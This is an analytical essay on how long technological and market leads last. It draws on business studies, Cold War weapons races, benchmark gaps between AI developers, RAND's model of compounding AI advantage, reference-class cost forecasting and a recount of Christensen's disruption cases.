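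Profits may follow a different timetable. In *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* (2003), Boulding and Christen found that being first brought higher profits for about 12 to 14 years, then lower profits because pioneers had higher costs. They used PIMS data, so even this mixed result leaves out pioneers that failed.

*Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence* (Golder, Irwin and Mitra, 2013) tracks market leaders in 125 categories, whether or not they were pioneers. It reports that half of leading brands lost their lead within 12 to 52 years, depending on the period and type of product. If the risk was constant, a leader had a 1.3% to 5.6% chance of losing its lead each year. Leaders lost their position faster in more recent periods and kept it longer when the economy was weak.

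The researchers recorded who led in 1921, 1962, 1982, 1995, 2000, 2005 and 2010. Tuck School of Business reports that the leader at one date still led at the next in 330 of 500 cases, and that a former leader regained first place in 18 cases, or 4%. A former leader can return only when the current one loses its place, which happened in 170 cases. Former leaders took about 11% of those openings, which is higher than 4% but still low.

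Checking so rarely also hides short interruptions. A brand that lost its lead in 1970 and regained it in 1975 would look like an unbroken leader from 1962 to 1982. *The Battle to Retain Market Leadership*, in strategy+business, describes a second dataset from the same study that tracked 883 categories every quarter from 2003 to 2008. In that dataset, 1,004 leaders that lost their position regained it within three quarters, but only 219 did so in the next 13.

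A more serious problem for anyone interested in technology is that the researchers dropped products whose popularity had collapsed, such as typewriters. A technology company can lose its market to a different product. Lieberman and Montgomery give the example of Digital Equipment Corporation, a successful pioneer of minicomputers that failed when personal computers took over. Dropping dying products excludes many such cases, so the study probably makes leadership look more secure than it is.

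Whether 12 or 52 years is a long time depends on how long a lead would last by luck alone. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate*, estimated this for 45 Japanese industries with about 23 years of data each. After adjusting for the fact that big firms' shares swing more, he treated the gap between the top two firms as a random walk, equally likely to widen or narrow whatever its size. Such gaps can last surprisingly long even if the leader is no more capable than its rival.

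Starting from the fifth year of data, the second-largest firm overtook the leader within 15 years in 11 industries. The random walk predicted about 15, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 19, so luck could explain the result. Sutton also looked at 18 industries in which the top two firms had drawn level. He divided the remaining years in half and checked whether one firm overtook the other in the second half. By chance this should have happened in nine industries, but it happened in only five, which suggests that leads last somewhat longer than they would by chance.

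He doubts that any single cause explains this. Cash register makers and margarine makers both introduced new products constantly, but market shares changed greatly in cash registers and barely moved in margarine, where rivals quickly copied every success. A different selection of industries might therefore give a different answer.

### Which duration matters for an AI company

An AI company's lead is the time between one developer reaching a capability and the next one reaching it. The closest historical match is the time before a competitor enters a new product's market. Agarwal and Gort's average of 3.4 years is therefore a better starting point than the decades for which some brands led their markets. But they count a competitor as soon as it enters, even if its product is much worse, so catching up could take longer. Researchers can directly measure the gaps between developers of current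 AI systems, so the historical average is most useful for capabilities that nobody has reached yet.

Market leadership, or which company will have the most customers, is a separate question from technological leadership. A company can keep its customers after a rival overtakes it technically, or have the best model and few customers. *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all growing, though the researchers warned that this might not last. Their growth shows that several companies can gain customers at once, but not how far apart their models are.

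Survival is the least informative of the three measures. A company can stay in business for decades without leading in anything, and one that disappears may have sold itself at a good price. Lieberman and Montgomery note that many technology start-ups aim to be bought.

The average wait for competitors also can't show whether one lead helps a company win the next. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) argues that AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that let an early leader become economically dominant. Memory chips are a partial precedent. Lieberman and Montgomery describe how Samsung earned high profits early in each generation of chips, when it had few competitors, and spent them on being first with the next. Samsung stayed ahead through a series of these temporary monopolies. An AI company could do the same even if rivals matched each of its models within months, provided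 the profits or research help from one model were enough to make it first with the next.

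## How long states and AI developers keep a lead

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, has argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage over all others even if AI improves gradually. While working on a follow-up, he asked readers of an online forum for examples of companies or research projects about three or more years ahead of their nearest competitors. He added that solid statistics would be best of all.

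Readers sent Kokotajlo anecdotes about long leads, including Google's search engine, Xerox's research centre in the 1970s, and an obscure field of computing in which a few people were supposedly ten years ahead. One reader pointed out that NASA could claim a fifty-year lead in sending people to the Moon, mostly because nobody else had thought it worth the money. The replies show that long leads exist, but not how common they are, because Kokotajlo hadn't asked about projects whose rivals caught up within months.

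### Six Cold War races

A table in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) comes closest to a count. It lists when ten countries acquired six technologies, and Bostrom estimates how many months separated the United States and the Soviet Union in each. Subtracting his dates also gives the third country's lag.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap | Third country, years after the first |
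|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 7 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months | Britain, 5 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 8 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 42 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 9 |
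| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 9 |

The rival caught up within four months in three of the six races and took at least three years in the other three. The median lead is 20 months, halfway between 4 and 36, but no actual lead was close to that length.

The median also depends on what counts as a fusion bomb. In August 1953, about nine months after the first American test, the Soviet Union tested a device that produced some fusion. In November 1955 it tested one that got most of its power from fusion. Bostrom's table gives the 1953 date, but his 36-month gap fits the 1955 test. Using the 1953 test would cut the median from 20 months to six and a half.

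Bostrom presents the six races as examples, and chose technologies that both superpowers valued for military or symbolic reasons. All six races involve nuclear weapons or rockets. The three short gaps come from the same few years of rocket development, so they are hardly independent. Every race also had two determined competitors, because a technology that only one superpower wanted would have produced no gap to measure.

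Other countries were much further behind, with the third arriving a median of 8.5 years after the first. Britain bought its long-range missiles from the United States. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a military innovation spreads slowly when it is expensive or when armed forces have to reorganise to use it, as they did for aircraft carriers. A lead over the closest rival can therefore be short while the lead over everyone else lasts for decades.

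Bostrom thinks leads have shortened over the centuries, as Agarwal and Gort found for commercial products. China kept silk-making to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans took about eleven centuries to master porcelain. But these secrets are famous because they lasted so long.

More competitors should also mean shorter leads. If projects' finishing times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one year, the expected gap between the first two is about 13.5 months with two projects, eight with five and six and a half with ten. AI has more serious developers than the Cold War had superpowers, so we should expect somewhat shorter leads even if progress is equally uneven.

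### How often being first mattered

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that being first to develop electricity, the car or the computer made a few people rich but hardly changed the balance of power. Every developed country now has all three. His main exceptions are weapons developed during wars. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons was brief because its enemies soon had them too, but it lasted long enough to matter in the Second World War.

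Alexander's explanation is that some technologies come in degrees. A country without stealth bombers has slightly worse bombers, while a country without nuclear weapons has only ordinary explosives. He expects AI to resemble the stealth bomber unless it crosses a threshold after which it rapidly improves itself.

This argument relies on a handful of very famous inventions, so it can't show how often being first matters. The verdict on each invention also depends on the period considered. One reader objected that the United States dominated car-making from about 1900 until the 1960s, which included both world wars, and that the German army of the Second World War had more horses than trucks. Others replied that Germany was short of oil and less industrialised, so winning an earlier race in car technology might not have helped it much. A list of winners can't settle such a dispute, because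 it doesn't separate the effect of being first from the effect of having a larger economy.

### Races with only one runner

The American atomic bomb project began partly out of fear of a German one. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Nazi Germany considered a crash programme and decided against it. Its experts expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist on the German project, couldn't guarantee success either. There is no good way to say how long the American lead over Germany was. A survey that counted it as a very long lead would make catching up look harder than it was, since Germany hardly tried.

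Abandoned projects cause a similar problem. In 1989, South Africa tested a rocket that may have been meant to launch satellites, but it cancelled the project in 1994. Its entry for satellite launches in Bostrom's table is a dash, the same as Pakistan's.

If a patient is still alive when a study ends, medical researchers normally record that the patient survived at least that long instead of dropping the patient from the data. A survey of technological leads could treat unfinished leads the same way, but only for the years in which a rival was trying to catch up. It would need the dates when each rival started and gave up, but Bostrom's table has only the dates of success.

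Secret programmes can cause a survey to name the wrong country or group as the leader. Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Academics published two of its central ideas in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s. Until officials confirmed this, any survey would have credited the academics with the lead. If the country in second place keeps its work secret, the leader's advantage looks longer than it was.

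### Weeks between companies, months between countries

Gaps between AI companies are easier to date because the companies announce their models and outsiders test them. The table shows when each company first released a model that reached a given score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

| Company | 150 points | 153 points | 155 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 5 February 2026 |
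| Google | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 19 February 2026 |
| Anthropic | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 |
| Meta | 8 April 2026 | 8 April 2026 | 8 April 2026 |
| Moonshot (China) | 20 April 2026 | Not by late May 2026 | Not by late May 2026 |

OpenAI reached 150 points more than three months before Google. Google then reached 153 points 23 days before OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic tied for first to reach 155 points, two weeks before Google.

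These dates are imprecise because the scores have margins of error several points wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.89 in November 2025, so a shortfall of about a tenth of a point accounts for ten weeks of Anthropic's delay in reaching 150. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so a company that holds back its best model will seem to have a smaller lead than it does.

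Most published figures compare the best closed models with the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest open-weight models have mostly been Chinese since 2024, so these figures also roughly measure the gap between the United States and China. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of about three months since January 2023. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months.

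A separate 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily see. Both gaps had been growing since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

### How two models can be both five and eight months apart

The length of a lead in months depends on which two dates are compared. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, above OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 in November 2025.

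One method is to pick a score and measure the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. At 150 points, the gap between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6 is more than eight months. At 151 points, the first closed model is Gemini 3 Pro and the gap is five months. The analysis of 17 benchmarks applies this method to many scores on each test, so that no single choice of score matters too much.

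For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI instead took the best open model on each day and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. If only the scores are compared, that date for Kimi K2.6 on its release day is the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out, about five months earlier. Epoch AI reports the average of these gaps over all the days in the period.

The measured gap depends on how "not significantly better" is defined. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI re-estimated the index many times on random resamples of the data and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of them. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average gap rose from four months to six. Under the more lenient 5% rule, noisier data make it easier for an open model to count as caught up, which tends to shorten the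 gap.

The increase from three months to four may mean very little. The earlier study by Epoch AI used a different method and covered almost three years instead of five months. Its average was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the newer figure.

The difference between results on public and private tests is harder to dismiss. Developers of open models may train more heavily on material that resembles the public benchmarks, which would inflate their models' scores on them. But testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to part of one supposedly private mathematics benchmark, which could have raised closed models' scores. The true gap between open and closed models may well lie between the public and private figures.

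A lead that stays constant in months can still mean a growing difference in ability. When AI's time horizon doubled every seven months, a four-month lead meant handling tasks about 1.5 times as long. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lead means handling tasks about 2.2 times as long.

### Leads that feed on themselves

The historical gaps are useful for forecasting only if a lead in AI works like earlier leads. Bostrom describes a case where it might not, in which an AI takes nine months to go from human level to doing most of its own improvement, and another three to become vastly superhuman. A project with a six-month lead would have a vastly superhuman AI three months before its rival's AI was doing most of its own improvement. A six-month gap, ordinary by Cold War standards, could therefore be decisive.

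In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Paul Christiano objects that new technologies usually spread across the world, or at least across an alliance. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and it usually gains more by selling the technology than by hoarding it. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Budgets have grown since 2014, and by the same arithmetic a team with $100 billion would have to become about 100 times more productive.

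RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* turns this dispute into a model of two competing economies. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. If we set hardware aside, the core of the model after the initial head start has faded is:

yearly change in Q = aQ + bD

yearly change in D = cQ + eD

Q is the quality gap and D is the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. If *a* is negative, the follower copies the leader and the quality gap tends to close. If *a* is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster. *b* measures how much a country learns from using AI, and *c* measures how strongly improvements in AI encourage wider use. *e* is always negative.

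A lead can grow even when *a* is negative, if *bc* exceeds *ae*. Suppose each gap would shrink at 20% a year on its own, so *ae* is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both above 0.2, *bc* exceeds 0.04 and the lead grows, because wider use improves the leader's AI and better AI widens its use faster than the follower can catch up.

RAND ran the full model 4,000 times with randomly chosen constants and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The two economies converged in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within twenty years. In the rest, the lead grew so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years.

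The length of the head start made little difference to whether the economies converged, and mainly affected how far apart they ended up. When investment responded quickly, a three-month head start led to a hundredfold gap in 46% of runs, and a two-year head start in 62%. If the model is right, we can learn more from whether anything made past leads grow than from how long they lasted.

The percentages deserve little weight because they depend on the ranges from which RAND draws the constants. RAND draws *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about five-eighths of the runs, and those runs produce 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The upper limit is based on the assumption that rivals fail to copy a quarter of the leader's gain from automated research. If that share were a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2 and *a* would be positive in about 40% of runs. The model also assumes that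 AI can replace human workers completely and that nobody loses control of it. RAND presents the results as what could happen under different assumptions and makes no claim about which assumptions are true.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States made wider use of machine tools and had more engineers trained to work with them. The United States became the leading economic power. On this view, a few months' lead on a benchmark matters less than how many firms and workers can put AI to good use. The share of people using AI was much lower in the United States than in Singapore.

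Ding's main evidence comes from only three industrial revolutions, and none of their technologies could do research on its own successor. His argument is strongest if *a* is negative. RAND's model also includes the benefits of wide use, so much of the disagreement is about whether better AI speeds up AI research by more than rivals can make up by copying.

METR attributed most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI's own contribution to research, so AI seems to have begun speeding up its own development in at least one company. But overall scores don't yet show leads in AI reinforcing themselves. In the first half of 2026, the leading American companies were still matching one another within weeks, and open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, close to their average for 2023–2025. The main reason to doubt the overall scores is that the gap on private benchmarks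 had been widening since early 2025.

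## Project databases and reference-class forecasting

Builders of roads, railways and computer systems often record the expected and actual cost of each project. *Reference-class forecasting* uses these records to set the budget for a new project. It is among the most practical applications of the outside view, and the British government has required it for large transport schemes since 2004.

### A curriculum that took eight years

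*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) illustrates reference-class forecasting with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

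Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this mistake the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate a plan's cost, duration and risks while overestimating its benefits. The expert had the relevant facts but didn't use them until somebody asked.

The story is itself a memorable precedent, and Kahneman might never have told it if the team had finished in two years. An experiment with new college students is better evidence. On average, they expected to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group, who first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, rated their prospects about 20% lower but were still overconfident.

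### From finished projects to a budget

In Flyvbjerg's three-step procedure, the planner chooses a class of finished projects, works out how their cost overruns were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The class has to be broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new project. The planner then decides what risk of an overrun is acceptable and adds the matching percentage, called an *uplift*, to the estimate.

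Flyvbjerg helped compile a reference class of 172 finished road projects for Britain's Department for Transport, and 80% of them overran their estimated costs by no more than 32%. A planner who accepts a 20% risk of overrunning therefore adds an uplift of 32% to the estimated cost. The table gives the department's 2004 uplifts and applies the rail figures to a metro line estimated to cost £300 million.

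| Accepted risk of an overrun | Uplift for roads | Uplift for rail | Budget for the metro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% | £420 million |
| 20% | 32% | 57% | £471 million |
| 10% | 45% | 68% | £504 million |

(Flyvbjerg's paper prints £504 million as the budget for a 20% risk, apparently by using the 68% uplift.)

Planners may know something useful about their own project, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a version of the method that allows for this. It moves the planner's own estimate towards the class average, depending on how predictable such projects are. A simple formula is:

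forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is 0 if such estimates have been worthless in the past and 1 if they have been perfect. The curriculum team guessed its project would take about two years, and the teams that finished took about eight and a half. If r were 0.2, the forecast would be 7.2 years.

The first recorded use of the British uplifts was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed plans for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter expected to spend £320 million, including a 25% allowance on a base cost of £255 million. The rail uplifts gave £357 million for a 50% risk of overrun and £400 million for a 20% risk. Arup thought even these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at a later stage of planning.

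### The Treasury's generic percentages

British departments that have no records of their own can use generic uplifts from HM Treasury, the finance ministry. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) applies a 66% uplift to an imaginary £100 million civil engineering project with unusual design requirements, raising the cost to £166 million. The planners then spend £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million. The base cost rises to £110 million and the uplift falls to £36 million, for a total of £146 million.

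Deducting the full £30 million looks too generous. The 66% is an average over past projects, and presumably only some of them ran into such a problem. If the problem had a 50% chance of occurring, preventing it would save £15 million on average.

Deductions like this also reintroduce the inside view. Under HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, independent checks should come before any reduction in an uplift, but one of its examples removes part of an uplift at no cost by considering only contractors who have done similar work.

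The generic uplifts come from Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002). The consultants looked at 80 projects and kept the 50 with enough information, which left few of each type. The average overrun for equipment and software development was 214%, though they noted that a single project had greatly affected this figure. The Treasury's table gives 200% for this category.

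### Flyvbjerg's databases and the heavy tail

Flyvbjerg's transport database started with 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries, and later grew to 806 and then 2,062. No complete list of such projects exists, so the researchers included every project whose data they judged valid and reliable, and drew partly on other people's studies. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) reports that 86% of transport projects overran and that the average overrun was 28%.

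Dams are riskier. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), about a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, found that a planner would need to add 104% to a dam's estimated cost to be 80% sure of staying within budget. Canadian dams had overrun by less on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Information technology (IT) projects follow a different pattern. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half came from American government agencies through freedom-of-information requests. The rest came from 29 companies that agreed to take part, out of 367 asked. The researchers had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of the projects.

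The median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated, and overruns were about as common as underruns. Yet the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, because a few went far over budget. The worst was a small software job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, about 280 times the estimate (after adjusting for inflation).

Above twice the estimate, the overruns fit a *power law*, a distribution in which very large values are much more common than under a normal curve. Let x be actual cost divided by estimated cost. Among projects with x above 2, the share that exceed any higher value of x is about

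(x/2)^(−1.3)

About 41% of these projects should therefore cost more than four times their estimates, 12% more than ten times and 5% more than twenty times. Such a distribution has infinite variance, so the usual margin-of-error formula doesn't work.

An average from a small sample can be badly wrong when the tail is this heavy. If 49 projects come in exactly on budget and the fiftieth is the $1,500 job, the average cost is 6.6 times the estimate, though without that job it would be 1. Most small samples contain no such overrun and make projects look safer than they are, while the few that contain one make them look far worse. Even 4,677 cases may be too few for a reliable average. When the researchers refitted the curve using only projects that cost at least seven times their estimates, it became so heavy-tailed that its average is in theory infinite.

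Percentiles are more stable, but they don't show how bad the worst cases are. Of the 4,677 projects, 495 (11%) were in the power-law tail. (The paper gives their share as 26.5%, which doesn't match its counts.) A budget of slightly more than twice the estimate would therefore have covered about 90% of the projects, but the fitted curve implies that those in the tail cost almost nine times their estimates on average. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) likewise warns that a 90th-percentile cost often fails to capture rare, extreme outcomes.

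A government with hundreds of IT projects must account for the average overrun, because it pays for the disasters too. For transport, Flyvbjerg advised that an investor with many projects could use the uplift that leaves a 50% chance of overrun, and cover overruns on some projects with savings on others. This would fail badly in IT, where the median project needs no uplift and savings, which can't exceed a project's whole budget, are too small to offset a project that costs twenty times its budget.

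The database also leaves out cancelled projects, because organisations seldom record their final costs. It therefore probably understates the risks of starting an IT project, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Whether the forecasts come true

An uplift set at the 80% level will necessarily cover about 80% of the projects used to calculate it, so only later projects can test it. Edinburgh's tram project can't provide that test, because the city later combined parts of two planned lines into one.

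Research on British rail projects is more informative. It found that cost estimates which already included uplifts and contingency allowances rose by only 7% on average during planning and construction. That is a good result, but an average can't show whether four out of five projects stayed within their 80% budgets, as they should if the method works.

A larger budget can also make its own forecast come true. Flyvbjerg concedes that managers may spend a reserve because it is there. If a metro line could have cost £420 million but its managers have £471 million and spend it all, the forecast will look accurate even though the public has overpaid by £51 million. A fair test of uplifts would compare both final costs and forecasting errors in similar projects with and without them.

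Reference-class forecasting depends on the past being a reasonable guide to the future, and there is better evidence for this. In Flyvbjerg's transport data, cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years, and the IT overruns showed no significant trend over 13 years.

Endorsements add little support for reference-class forecasting. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) quotes Kahneman as calling the method the "single most important piece of advice" for more accurate forecasting, but the same words appeared in Flyvbjerg's paper five years before the book the study cites.

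### The dispute over the data

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui made the harshest attack on the transport database in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), objecting to the methods and conclusions of the original study of 258 projects. Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors, all of whom had published work using the data, theories or methods under attack, replied the same year.

Researchers disagree about which budget to measure cost overruns from. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget when the contract is signed, and say that an earlier baseline inflates overruns. Flyvbjerg's team uses the budget at the decision to build, which may be years earlier. The contract budget is the right baseline for judging a contractor, and the earlier one for judging whether politicians knew what they were approving. A forecaster can use either if the estimates for the new project and the past projects come from the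 same stage.

The critics also called the sample unrepresentative and accused the researchers of cherry-picking. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that it is unrepresentative and point out that the original study said so. They argue that the true overruns are probably larger, since well-run projects keep better records and managers of bad ones have reasons to hide theirs. This is plausible, but there could also be a bias in the other direction, because scandalous overruns attract auditors and journalists who put the costs on record. The reply also defends the sample's size by citing the statistical significance of the results, but significance can't correct for unrepresentative cases.

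Other studies found very different overrun rates. Love's own earlier study of 58 Australian transport projects found overruns in 95% of them, even when measured from the contract. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank that the critics cited, found overruns in only 34% of projects in its larger dataset. According to the reply, Grattan had removed 56 of the 542 projects as outliers and assumed that projects with no early cost data had no early overruns. Both choices lower the figure. Among 51 projects that Grattan researched by hand, 65% overran, by an average of 52%.

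The complaint about undisclosed records is the hardest to answer. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that ideally the data would be public, but that the organisations supplying them often insist on confidentiality. They also say that anyone who alleges cherry-picking must prove it, which outsiders can hardly do without the records. The critics have not shown that the selection was dishonest. Other researchers support the broad finding that large transport projects tend to overrun, but few people can check the data behind the exact uplifts.

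The two sides also disagree about causes. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blame changes of plan and complexity. Flyvbjerg's team blames optimism and deception, and cites planners who admitted to lowering their estimates to win funding. Their reply argues that honest errors would produce about as many underruns as overruns. The later IT data had roughly that balance. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the extreme IT overruns to faults in one component setting off problems in others, which is closer to the critics' emphasis on complexity.

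An uplift can be applied without settling why planners underestimate costs, but getting planners to use it might require knowing the reason. Those who are merely too hopeful should welcome a correction, but those who understate costs to win funding will resist it unless somebody penalises bad forecasts.

### Data centres and AI software

Reference-class forecasting should suit the construction side of AI, but the right reference class barely exists yet. *Data centre construction cost trends*, by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, reports that the cost per watt of traditional cloud data centres rose 5.5% in its 2025 index. It says that extensive global benchmark data are not yet available for data centres designed for AI.

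Estimates vary widely depending on which reference class is borrowed. Suppose a British department plans a £1 billion AI data centre, with £400 million for the building and £600 million for equipment and software. The Treasury treats high-technology facilities as non-standard buildings, which have an uplift of 51%, so the whole project would come to £1.51 billion. If the department treats the equipment and software as a separate project, as the guidance recommends, that part gets a 200% uplift, the building keeps its 51%, and the total is £2.4 billion. The higher figure is hard to believe if most of the £600 million pays for chips at an agreed price. The 200% also comes from only a handful of projects, one of which distorted the average.

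The building boom may also make older records too optimistic. Iacobacci reports in *US Data Centre Boom Raises Costs Across Construction Markets* that construction costs in the main American data-centre markets are rising about twice as fast as the national average, as projects compete for workers. Projects are therefore likely to overrun together, so a company building ten sites can't rely on savings at one to cover losses at another.

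Delays are easier to observe than final costs. Delfineo (2026), summarising a *Financial Times* article from April, reports an estimate by the analytics company SynMax that about 40% of American data-centre projects due in 2026 were at risk of finishing more than three months late. At a planned ten-building campus in Texas for OpenAI, construction was visible on only one building. This evidence comes from looking at current projects, so it is closer to the inside view. The 40% estimate also counts projects at risk, some of which may have finished on time.

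The 5,392 IT projects are a natural starting point for AI software projects, but all of them finished by 2014, so they can't show whether AI has changed the cost of writing software. A company commissioning a customer-service system could still learn from them that a budget based on the typical project leaves it exposed to a rare but ruinous overrun.

### What a budget can't say about abilities

None of these records can show what an AI system will be able to do. An overrun is the difference between a plan and the finished project. A data centre is finished when it opens, but there is no agreed point at which a project to build AI that can do research as well as people is finished. Developers may spend exactly what they budgeted on training a model and still find it more or less capable than they expected.

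Construction forecasts still matter for AI progress, because a late data centre can delay the training planned for it. But a three-month delay at one site might not set AI back by three months, since the developer may have other sites, and better algorithms reduce the computing power that training needs.

Flyvbjerg himself warns that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes with no precedent. A database of completed projects also leaves out failed attempts, such as the 40% of teams that never finished, which may have been the curriculum expert's most important figure. A forecast of whether AI will reach some ability needs to include such failures, and adding a percentage to a budget or deadline can't account for them.

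## Recounting the cases behind popular claims about technology

Many popular claims about technology rest on a list of examples instead of a database. A researcher can test such a claim by checking every example on the list or, if the claim is that something never happens, by searching for counterexamples. Researchers have done this for three claims that people often apply to AI: that established firms always fall to newcomers, that warnings about technology always prove wrong, and that nobody can stop a useful technology.

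### The 77 examples of disruption

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, set out his theory of *disruptive innovation* in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). Established firms keep improving their products for their best customers until the products do more than most people need. A newcomer then offers something simpler and cheaper, though worse by the usual standards. The established firms could compete but see little profit in it, and the newcomer improves until it takes over their market. Christensen developed the theory from the history of hard-disk drives, an industry he considered unlike any other. He later wrote that disruptors displace market leaders "nearly every time".

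In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (*MIT Sloan Management Review*, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory on its own examples, the 77 cases in Christensen's first two books, the second written with Michael Raynor. They interviewed at least one expert on each case. King (2017) reports in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* that 58% of the experts were academics. The others had written histories of the industries, analysed them for investors or worked in them. The interviewers didn't mention disruption until the end, so that opinions about the theory wouldn't influence the answers.

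| Element of the theory | Cases that fit | A case that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 (69%) | Local butchers before large-scale meatpacking |
| The products had overshot what customers needed | 17 (22%) | Surgery before endoscopy |
| Established firms were able to respond | 47 (61%) | Postal services facing email |
| Established firms floundered | 48 (62%) | Law schools facing online rivals |
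| All four | 7 (9%) | |

The seven full matches include Amazon, Salesforce and the accounting program QuickBooks. Overshooting is the element that cases most often failed to match. A health care expert asked what overshooting would mean for surgery: "too little risk of death?"

If the four elements were unrelated, four or five of the 77 cases would still have all of them by chance. Seven cases did, which is not many more, so the elements show little sign of tending to occur together, even in examples that the theory's supporters chose. The experts often had other explanations for what happened. In at least 40% of the cases, changing conditions had given large businesses a bigger advantage, and in at least 30% the newcomers outnumbered the established firms, so a newcomer was likely to find the best business model.

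The magazine also printed responses by Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman, in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. Vázquez Sampere objects that the theory has more than four elements, and that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries. (King's later article gives the number of experts as 82.) The first objection doesn't help the theory, because adding elements could only reduce the number of full matches. The second is stronger, because King and Baatartogtokh sided with the theory when experts on the same case disagreed, so asking more experts about each case would probably have produced more matches.

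The economist Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015), calls their reading of the theory "very literal". A looser version that dropped overshooting would fit more cases, but overshooting is supposed to give the newcomer its opening. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), complain that people have widely misunderstood and misapplied the theory. They may be right, but other people's misunderstandings can't explain why Christensen and Raynor's own examples don't fit.

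Predictions made in advance are a better defence. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) reports that forecasts published in 2004 held in four of six industries, though coin tosses would do at least as well about a third of the time. In a stronger test, researchers who didn't know the outcomes used the theory to predict which of 48 new ventures inside the chip-maker Intel would survive, and it improved their predictions by a statistically significant amount. Only about 10% of the ventures survived, so this sample includes plenty of failures, but the survival of a venture within one company is very different from the fall of a market leader.

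The recount is enough to reject the claim that incumbents always fall, since established firms avoided floundering in 38% of the cases. Christensen and Raynor picked these cases as examples of disruption, so the share is probably higher across all markets that a new technology enters. "Floundered" meant only a substantial loss of market share, which a firm can survive.

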